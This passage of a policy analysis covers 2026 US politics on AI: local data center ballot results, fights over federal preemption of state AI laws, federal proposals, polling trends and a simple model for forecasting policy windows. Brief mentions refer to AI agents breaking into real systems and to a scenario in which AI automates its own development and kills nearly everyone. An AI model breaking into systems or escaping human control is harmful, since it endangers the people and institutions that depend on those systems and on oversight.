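On November 3, 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot contests related to data centers, and the side opposing development won 40. Bonatesta (2026) reported the results for Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks elections, in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests*.

| What was on the ballot | Contests | Result |
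|---|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 | Approved |
| Partial bans, such as bans on large data centers | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month pauses | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| Non-binding statements of opposition | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statements of support | 7 | Rejected |
| Permission to use particular land | 5 | Rejected |
| Terms for a village's talks with a developer | 1 | Rejected |
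| Extra review of large developments | 1 | Rejected |

Developers won only in the last row. Of their 40 defeats, nine were non-binding and 31 had direct legal effect. Seventeen of those 31 were full or partial bans.

The contests were also concentrated in two states. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois, about two-thirds of the total. Four of Ohio's were requests to rezone residential land in the city of Wilmington, and voters rejected all of them.

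Towns that hold such votes aren't typical, because somebody there cared enough to put the question on the ballot. But the results match broader opinion. Kump (2026), in the newsletter essay *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?*, cites an Associated Press survey in which about three in four November 3 voters opposed a new data center in their community. Quinnipiac found almost the same level of opposition in September, at 72%. According to Mills, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily also saw little difference in how Democratic and Republican areas voted on restrictions.

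The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected the extra review by 325 to 105. The proposal wouldn't have affected the multibillion-dollar data center a company was already building there. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the mayor, who opposed the review, warned against reading the result as a simple verdict on data centers.

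On December 1, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, allowed their local government to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a $6.6 billion data center already under construction, according to Platt (2026), in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*. The two Clarksville questions concerned the financing, not whether to build, according to McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. Opponents of development had won 46 of the year's first 47 contests, so the Clarksville votes bring their record to 46 of 49. Hollis, Maine, votes on a 180-day pause on December 8, and Mandan, North Dakota, votes on a ban on large data centers a week later.

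In both Harwood and Clarksville, a large project was already going ahead. People may be more willing to accept a data center once they expect its tax revenue and have little chance of stopping it, but evidence from two small towns isn't enough to establish this.

The votes came after a long local fight over data centers. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to them, reports in *Q1 2026* that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March. It also counts more than 300 state bills on data centers in the first six weeks of the year and proposals for statewide pauses in 14 states.

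Opponents of data centers also had a proposal ready, because towns have used zoning and temporary pauses for decades and a campaigner can copy one town's wording for the next. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Conserve Ohio, a group with supporters in both parties, backed restrictions in ten Ohio cities and villages, and that all ten passed.

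The results can't show how much of the opposition came from the wider fears about AI described earlier. Trapnell lists voters' worries as water, electricity, land and noise, and people might have objected just as strongly to a huge factory.

Many winning candidates for higher office had also promised restrictions. *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, an Associated Press story published by KSL, cites a Data Center Watch count in which 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported stronger rules for data centers and 12 supported bans or pauses. Some had changed position during the campaign. David Crowley, the governor-elect of Wisconsin, opposed a pause at first but supported one after his Republican opponent attacked him for opposing it.

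The same story says that data centers weren't a top issue for most voters, which fits Cygnal's post-election poll. But Mills reports that its respondents also placed AI companies and data centers among the industries Democrats should crack down on. A candidate could therefore gain a little and lose almost nothing by opposing data centers, which is enough to change politicians' positions even if hardly anyone votes based on the issue.

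### Do the votes restrain AI or only move construction?

Local opposition to data centers has so far probably moved and delayed construction more than it has restrained AI. A town's ban applies only within its borders, so a developer can look for land in the next county. Kump argues that data centers will go wherever people can't refuse them. If he is right, the burden will fall on communities with less political power, and the total amount of computing will hardly change.

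Delays still reduce a company's capacity for a time. If a company plans ten data centers of equal size, loses two to local votes and needs an extra year to replace them, it will have 80% of its planned capacity for that year and all of it afterwards. Data Center Watch's $130 billion figure includes both blocked and delayed projects, so much of that money may still go into data centers, in the same towns or elsewhere.

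Statewide action would be much harder to avoid. The governors-elect of Georgia, a major center of construction, and Maine have called for pauses on data centers, according to Ruddock. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* expect the results of the governors' races to slow development. City councils have also acted since the election. Edmond, Oklahoma, for example, extended its pause until the end of June 2027 (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

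Milder rules could instead help data center projects go ahead by calming local opposition. Owens (2026), in *Data center development in flux after midterm election results*, cites an expert who thinks this would happen if data centers had to pay their own utility costs and limit their use of clean water. OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. Two days after the election, it published new commitments to the communities around its data centers and asked policymakers for clear rules.

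Even a real shortage of computing power wouldn't necessarily reduce any particular harm, because a company that ran short could limit free chatbots and keep training its most powerful model, or do the reverse. A ban on data centers gives the public no say over which AI systems a company builds or how it tests them, though someone who fears catastrophe might welcome any slowdown.

### What did the 99–1 vote show?

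In May 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a large tax and spending bill. Lawyers call this kind of federal override of state law *preemption*. The ban would have blocked enforcement of Colorado's law on AI bias and any later state laws on chatbots or catastrophic risk, which gave people with very different fears about AI a shared reason to oppose it.

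Child-safety groups, musicians, campaigners against catastrophic risk, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors all opposed the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version that exempted some laws protecting children and artists. She then abandoned it, saying it would still let technology companies exploit children, creators and conservatives. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

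Senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clear he had lost. Many Republicans objected because they thought the federal government shouldn't overrule the states, whatever the subject. And the ban was a small part of a bill that Republican leaders badly wanted to pass, so they had good reason to drop anything that threatened it.

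The vote does show that people worried about children and people worried about catastrophe can work together to stop something without agreeing on a remedy. A parent and a researcher who fears extinction can both want states to keep their powers, even if one wants age checks and the other wants limits on training.

Some evidence suggests that the two concerns can also support new rules. In autumn 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors and another to require developers of the most advanced AI to submit to federal testing. But senators could support one bill without the other.

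### Can preemption split the coalition?

Later attempts to preempt state AI laws have tended to exempt child safety laws. After an effort to add preemption to a defense bill failed in December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It set up a team of government lawyers to challenge them in court, and directed officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them but not those protecting children. An executive order can't itself cancel a state law, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were increasingly regulating AI six months later.

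In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would for three years override state laws related to AI *development*, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That wording would probably threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which regulate how companies develop the most powerful models, more than SB 243, which regulates a product. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

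If child-safety groups accept such an exemption, campaigners against catastrophic risk will lose their most popular allies. So far, though, Congress has not passed a general ban on state AI laws, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override them since December 2025. Privacy campaigners, state officials and people who oppose data centers have their own reasons to resist preemption, so the coalition doesn't depend on just two groups.

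Its members may still disagree about which laws to pass. Mills reports that Nick Penniman, of the reform group Issue One, understood the case for starting with children but thought AI was moving too fast for policymakers to address one issue at a time. He wanted a federal agency that could evaluate AI systems before release. Persily thought existing liability law could handle some specific harms but would be inadequate for existential risk. Someone who wants justice for Garcia may be satisfied with the right to sue, but that right would be of little use after a catastrophe.

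### What has Washington proposed in 2026?

The two most ambitious federal proposals of autumn 2026 both respond to catastrophic risk, but they differ greatly. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI far more capable than people, as well as systems with traits that might lead to it. The bill would also pause advanced AI development in the meantime. In November, Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a critical article in the magazine *Reason*.

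Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set out the other proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block dangerous training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let a large company shape the rules to suit itself.

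Attention came before both proposals, since AI company employees had called for a slower pace in July and company heads joined them in September. But only the Sanders-Casar proposal is a bill. It threatens the developers' main business, and the same kind of threat made limits on fossil fuels difficult. Amodei's plan would be easier for companies to accept, but someone still has to turn it into a bill and find the votes.

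Trump's statements changed several times that autumn. On September 14, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On October 4, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the *Washington Examiner*'s *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

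By early November, Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on November 19, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). In the same speech, he said AI's bad elements needed careful management.

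Public attention is one possible reason for the softer tone. Most Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and an election was coming. The company heads' warnings may have mattered more, since he could hardly blame them on people who dislike the industry. Reports of AI agents breaking into real systems had also made AI a matter for national security officials, which may be why he put an intelligence chief in charge. The order of events doesn't show which of these reasons mattered.

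The president changed what he said more than what he did. He created an institution, which a president can do in a day, but supported no binding limits on AI companies. This fits Walgrave and Van Aelst's finding that news coverage affects speeches more than laws.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects them to want strict AI rules. Trump could veto those rules, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. Londono hopes this will push both sides toward light regulation. If it does, rules on children's use of chatbots have a better chance than a ban on superintelligence, because many Republicans already support such rules and most AI companies could comply with them.

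## Will concern about AI safety last, and can the next policy window be foreseen?

Americans will probably still be worried about AI at the 2028 presidential election. Their concern jumped after ChatGPT's release, slipped on some measures in 2024, and was back near its 2023 level by 2026. But liberals' and conservatives' views on AI have begun to diverge, which could make federal AI legislation harder to pass. Forecasters can't predict the date of the next policy window, but they can estimate the odds of one and say in advance what would change them.

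### Did concern fall back after 2023?

Few pollsters have kept asking Americans the same question about AI over several years, and Our World in Data calls comparable long-run data rare. Comparing different polls is a poor substitute because small changes in wording can shift the answers substantially, as Roser warns.

The longest series in the table below comes from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers four years. The question about human extinction goes back to April 2023, when YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov asked it again that November. The 2024 figure for this question is from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, which describes a survey with the same wording. Quinnipiac University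 Poll (2026) has a shorter series on daily life.

| Share of Americans who | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Think AI does more harm than good | – | – | 40% | 31% | 31% | 39% |
| Are concerned that AI will end the human race | – | – | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 36% (December) | 37% (March), 43% (June) | – |
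| Expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives | – | – | – | – | 44% (April) | 55% (March), 53% (September) |

Concern fell on two of these measures but then mostly recovered. Fear of extinction dropped by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, then rose by seven by June 2025. The share who thought AI did more harm than good fell by nine points in a year, mostly because people over 30 changed their minds, according to Gallup (2024). It then rose by eight points in 2026.

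Pew's measure hardly moved. Many of the people who left Gallup's negative group probably decided that AI's harms and benefits balance out, but people who believe that can still feel more concerned than excited. Concern in Pew's surveys rose 14 points between 2022 and 2023, and none of that rise had been lost three years later. If public concern had followed Downs's cycle, much of the rise should have faded by then.

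The recovery began without an obvious shock. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. This rise came before newspapers covered Adam Raine's death and more than a year before the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. The share was 46% in spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026). So concern can grow without a focusing event, and forecasters who watch only for disasters could miss it.

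Although Pew's overall average has held steady, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while the share among those aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%. Gallup found a similar rise, from 30% to 47%, in the share of young adults who believe AI does more harm than good. Concern could last for decades if young people keep these views as they age, but many of them are just starting careers and might become less concerned if they find good jobs.

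It is less clear that people have become more afraid for their own jobs. YouGov found that 35% of workers were concerned about losing their job or hours to AI in July 2023, and 36% were in April 2026. On a similar question, Quinnipiac found 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. The share of Americans who told Pew that AI would reduce jobs in general rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

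The trend outside the United States is harder to establish. In Britain, YouGov (2023) found a ten-point jump in the share naming AI as a top threat to human survival, after six years of asking. In September 2026, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported another rise during a week of public warnings. But *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) describes a Gallup survey in which positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. Lasting worry in the United States and Britain wouldn't guarantee pressure for regulation elsewhere.

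### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing human extinction has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Even if each survey included only 300 liberals, chance would rarely produce a change of more than about eight points, so the 19-point rise is almost certainly real. The conservatives' figures are harder to interpret because their concern could have fallen in 2024 and then risen again.

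Other surveys suggest that the partisan gap opened recently. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that the parties were level on Pew's question in June 2025. Early in 2026, YouGov found a modest gap on whether any technology would end humanity. By September, YouGov was reporting wide gaps on other questions about AI, as were Ortutay and Sanders.

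| Date | View | Liberals or Democrats | Conservatives or Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% | 45% |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% |
| February–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end humanity | 46% | 37% |
| September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% | 44% |
| September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
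| September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% |

Republicans used to be the more worried party. In 2023, about 59% of them told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 46% of Democrats. One possible explanation for the shift is that people worry more about a powerful technology when the other party runs the government. Joe Biden was president in 2023, and Donald Trump, who has pushed for rapid AI development, was president in 2026. If this is the main cause, the gap could reverse when a Democrat next becomes president. But it can't be the only cause, because Democrats' concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, while Biden was in office.

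There is also good evidence that the division is still shallow. Clearer Thinking, a website that runs psychology research, found in October 2025 that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Most Democrats and Republicans also told AP-NORC in September that keeping AI under human control was highly important.

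Voters don't yet clearly favor either party on AI. In a March NBC News poll, 20% of voters thought Republicans were better at handling AI and 19% thought Democrats were (Greek Courier, 2026). Both shares were lower than either party's on any other issue in the poll. In the September AP-NORC survey, only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to deal with AI.

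Agreement on human control does little to prevent partisanship, because the survey question doesn't cover who would exercise the control or what it would cost. In a 2025 Pew survey, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. The two groups could agree that AI needs rules and still fight over a new federal agency, just as climate change became divisive once the debate turned to taxes and regulation.

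Worry has started to divide along party lines, but support for government action mostly hasn't. The gap in worry will probably last through 2028 if Trump keeps opposing strong rules and Democrats in Congress keep proposing them. Whether it becomes permanent depends largely on what party leaders do next. A Republican presidential candidate who campaigned on AI safety could narrow the gap. A Democratic nominee who made a pause a central promise might turn many worried Republicans against the idea.

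### What could keep people worried?

Wider use of AI doesn't seem to have made Americans less concerned about it. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from a third in 2024 to about half, while concern stayed level. Bad news might have offset any calming effect of using AI.

Frequent AI users can like the technology and still fear it. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of frequent users were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. In 2025, 51% of weekly users expected AI to have a positive effect on society, while 27% expected a negative one. People who choose to use AI differ from those who don't, so these figures can't show what would happen if everyone else started using it, but they suggest that the public could remain worried about catastrophe even if chatbot use became widespread.

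Many Americans may also be surprised by how much AI improves. In April 2026, YouGov asked how AI compared with professionals at various tasks and how it would compare in ten years. For creating software, 34% thought AI was better now and 37% expected it to be better in ten years. For scientific research, the shares were 26% and 28%. AI has been improving much faster than those answers imply. People who expected almost no change could become more worried when they see an AI do work they thought only people could do.

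Permanent institutions can keep AI safety in the news between crises. SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, requires the state's emergency office to publish an anonymized summary of incident reports every year from 2027, which will give reporters a regular occasion to write about AI failures. The British AI Security Institute publishes test results even when there is no crisis. But these publications won't keep many people worried if the press doesn't cover them, and a government can cut an institute's budget.

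The effect of warnings from insiders is less certain. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If a company repeats the same warning every year while building stronger systems, the warning will probably have less effect each time.

### What could wear the worry down?

Failed predictions could damage the catastrophic-risk framing more than the others, because campaigners sometimes attach dates to it, whereas warnings about fraud or chatbots that harm children don't depend on a deadline. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors presented as one plausible path, has AI automating its own development in 2027, and in one version AI kills nearly everyone by 2030. Many people will remember only the year in the title, and if 2027 passes uneventfully,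 opponents of regulation will find the scenario easy to mock.

A recession or war would probably draw attention away from AI without ending people's worry about it, as COVID-19 did with climate change. The United States was at war with Iran in autumn 2026, and most Americans still told pollsters that AI was moving too fast. A crisis limits what Congress can take up more than it limits what the public worries about, though. A committee that works on emergency spending all spring may not reach an AI bill before the summer recess.

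New laws could also satisfy the public, as Wlezien's thermostat model predicts, but there is no sign of that yet. California and New York passed their main AI laws in 2025, but the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% that April to 74% in March 2026. In YouGov's survey a few days later, 75% wanted more regulation of AI and 4% wanted less. A prominent federal law would be a better test, since most people outside those two states may not have heard of their laws.

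Industry campaigns are more likely to change what politicians do than how worried people are about AI. Leading the Future, a $100 million political network backed by Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025, and Mills reports that its groups supported candidates from both parties in the 2026 elections. It resembles Fairshake, a network funded by cryptocurrency companies. Fairshake spent more than $100 million on the 2024 elections, largely on advertisements that didn't mention cryptocurrency. A group that spends this way can reward or punish politicians for their positions on AI without changing voters' views of AI.

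The network's first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Targeting him gave other legislators a reason to hesitate before sponsoring similar bills. But supporters of regulation have money too. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favors AI safeguards. Campaign money didn't stop politicians from responding to voters on data centers, either. Mills reports that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached.

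Industry has more room to persuade people about technical questions, such as whether federal law should override state law. In an April 2026 YouGov poll, 40% of respondents opposed the federal government blocking states' AI laws, 31% were in favor and 30% weren't sure. An advertisement about "one national standard" might win over many of the undecided without making them less worried about AI.

### How could someone forecast a policy window?

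A simple model treats policy windows as the result of events that happen at random. Suppose that λ events a year are serious enough to open a window, and that each has a probability p of arriving when a proposal is ready and politicians are willing to act. Then λp events a year will open a window on average, or λpT in T years. If the events are independent and occur at a steady rate, the probability that none of them opens a window is e^(−λpT). The chance of at least one is therefore:

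chance = 1 − e^(−λpT)

If 1.5 events occur a year and each has a 0.2 probability of opening a policy window, λpT over two years is 0.6. The chance of at least one window is 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45%.

These inputs are illustrative, but past events give a rough idea of reasonable values. Three stories in the two years to September 2026 might count as relevant events, or 1.5 a year: Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI, Raine's death, and the company heads' call for a slowdown. The count could fall to one under a stricter definition or rise to ten under a looser one, so a forecaster has to define a relevant event before counting.

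Gun control offers a rough guide to p. News coverage of it peaked six times between 2008 and 2025, and Congress passed one major gun law in that period, in June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. One success in six suggests a p of about 17%, but with so few cases, the result is statistically compatible with anything from below 1% to above 60%. AI may also be easier to legislate on than guns, since the parties have argued about it for much less time.

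| Events a year (λ) | Probability that each opens a window (p) | Years (T) | Chance of at least one window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2 | 70% |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 2 | 70% |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 4 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 2 | 14% |

Doubling any one input has the same effect. Campaigners have little control over how often AI goes wrong, but they can raise p by drafting bills and finding sponsors before an incident.

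The inputs also depend on the policy. A new state law on children's chatbots might have a p of 0.8, because dozens of legislatures could act and many have examples to copy. That would give a 91% chance of a window opening in at least one state within two years. A federal limit on training the most powerful models might have a p of 0.03, which would give a 9% chance. Both values of p are guesses, but because the chances could differ this much, a single forecast for "AI policy" would be of little use to someone like Nora's mother, who wants a particular bill.

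### Why might the model be wrong?

Real events are unlikely to be independent, because the same politicians respond to them. Suppose a forecaster doesn't know whether the new Congress will be willing to act. If there is a 50% chance that p is 0.4 and a 50% chance that it is zero, the average is still 0.2, but the chance of a window in two years drops from 45% to 35%, because no event would open a window if Congress were unwilling.

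Events may also come in bursts. One flawed AI model can cause several incidents, and after the first scandal reporters look for others. If the same 1.5 events a year came in groups of three, and politicians were ready either for all three or for none, the chance would fall to 18%.

Learning, by contrast, makes later events more likely to open a policy window. A failed attempt can leave behind a draft bill, an experienced sponsor and an organized group of parents. If the first event had only a 0.1 probability of opening a window but each later one had 0.4, the overall chance of a window would be about 57%. Scott Wiener's SB 53 followed this pattern, coming a year after his earlier bill failed.

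Elections, treaty deadlines and court rulings can also open windows without an alarming event. If the change of control in Congress in January 2027 has a 20% chance of opening one, the overall chance of a window rises from 45% to 56%. But a window doesn't guarantee a law, and if only half of the windows opened by alarming events lead to one, the chance that such an event leads to a law is about 26%. Trump can also veto federal bills until his term ends in January 2029.

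A forecaster also needs a definition of a window that doesn't depend on whether a law passed. The forecaster could count a window as open if a committee approves an AI bill within six months of an event, and score each prediction by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the window opened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 45% scores 0.20 if no window opens and 0.30 if one does. A single result is very little evidence of the forecaster's skill, but separate forecasts for 50 state legislatures would soon show whether the forecasts beat a guess of 50% every time, which always scores 0.25.

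### What are the signs to watch in 2027 and 2028?

The thresholds below are judgments, and the poll dates assume that pollsters keep to their recent schedules.

| Date | Indicator | Sign of lasting concern or a likelier window | Sign of fading concern or a less likely window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | California's first summary of AI incidents | Serious incidents lead to hearings | Few incidents, or almost no coverage |
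| Mid-2027 | Pew and Gallup repeat their questions | Pew's figure stays above 50% and Gallup's above 39% | Pew's falls below 45% and Gallup's returns to 31% |
| August 2027 | AI bills in Congress | A committee approves one with votes from both parties | Hearings only, or votes along party lines |
| September 2027 | Gap between liberals and conservatives on extinction, 17 points in 2026 | Below 10 points | Above 25 points |
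| December 2027 | EU rules on high-risk uses of AI | They apply on time | Lawmakers postpone them again |
| January 31, 2028 | Political groups report their 2027 fundraising | Supporters of regulation raise nearly as much as Leading the Future | Opponents raise several times more |
| Early 2028 | Presidential primaries | Leading candidates in both parties propose AI rules | Only one party's candidates do, or none do |
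| November 2028 | Share of voters who rank AI in their top two issues, 6% in Jain's 2026 figures | Above 10% | 3% or less |

Votes in Congress are a better guide to the next policy window than the polls, which measure worry. Concern could stay high throughout 2027 without any bill leaving committee. Laws could also pass when concern is low, as the state laws on AI personhood did.

A fall in average concern about AI could mean that people have become less worried, or that the pollster reached different people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center can help distinguish these explanations, because its second 2026 survey reinterviewed 1,241 people from the first. If the center keeps interviewing the same people, it can show who has changed their mind and whether Republicans and Democrats are still moving apart.

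The most useful indicators are those that change an input in the model. If a committee approves an AI bill with support from both parties by the end of August 2027, a forecaster might raise p from 0.2 to 0.4, which gives a 55% chance of another window in the 16 months to the end of 2028. If the committee splits along party lines, the forecaster might lower p to 0.1, which gives 18%. Another death linked to a chatbot or another AI break-in would be equally likely in both cases, but in the second, campaigners might do better to take their bill to a state legislature.
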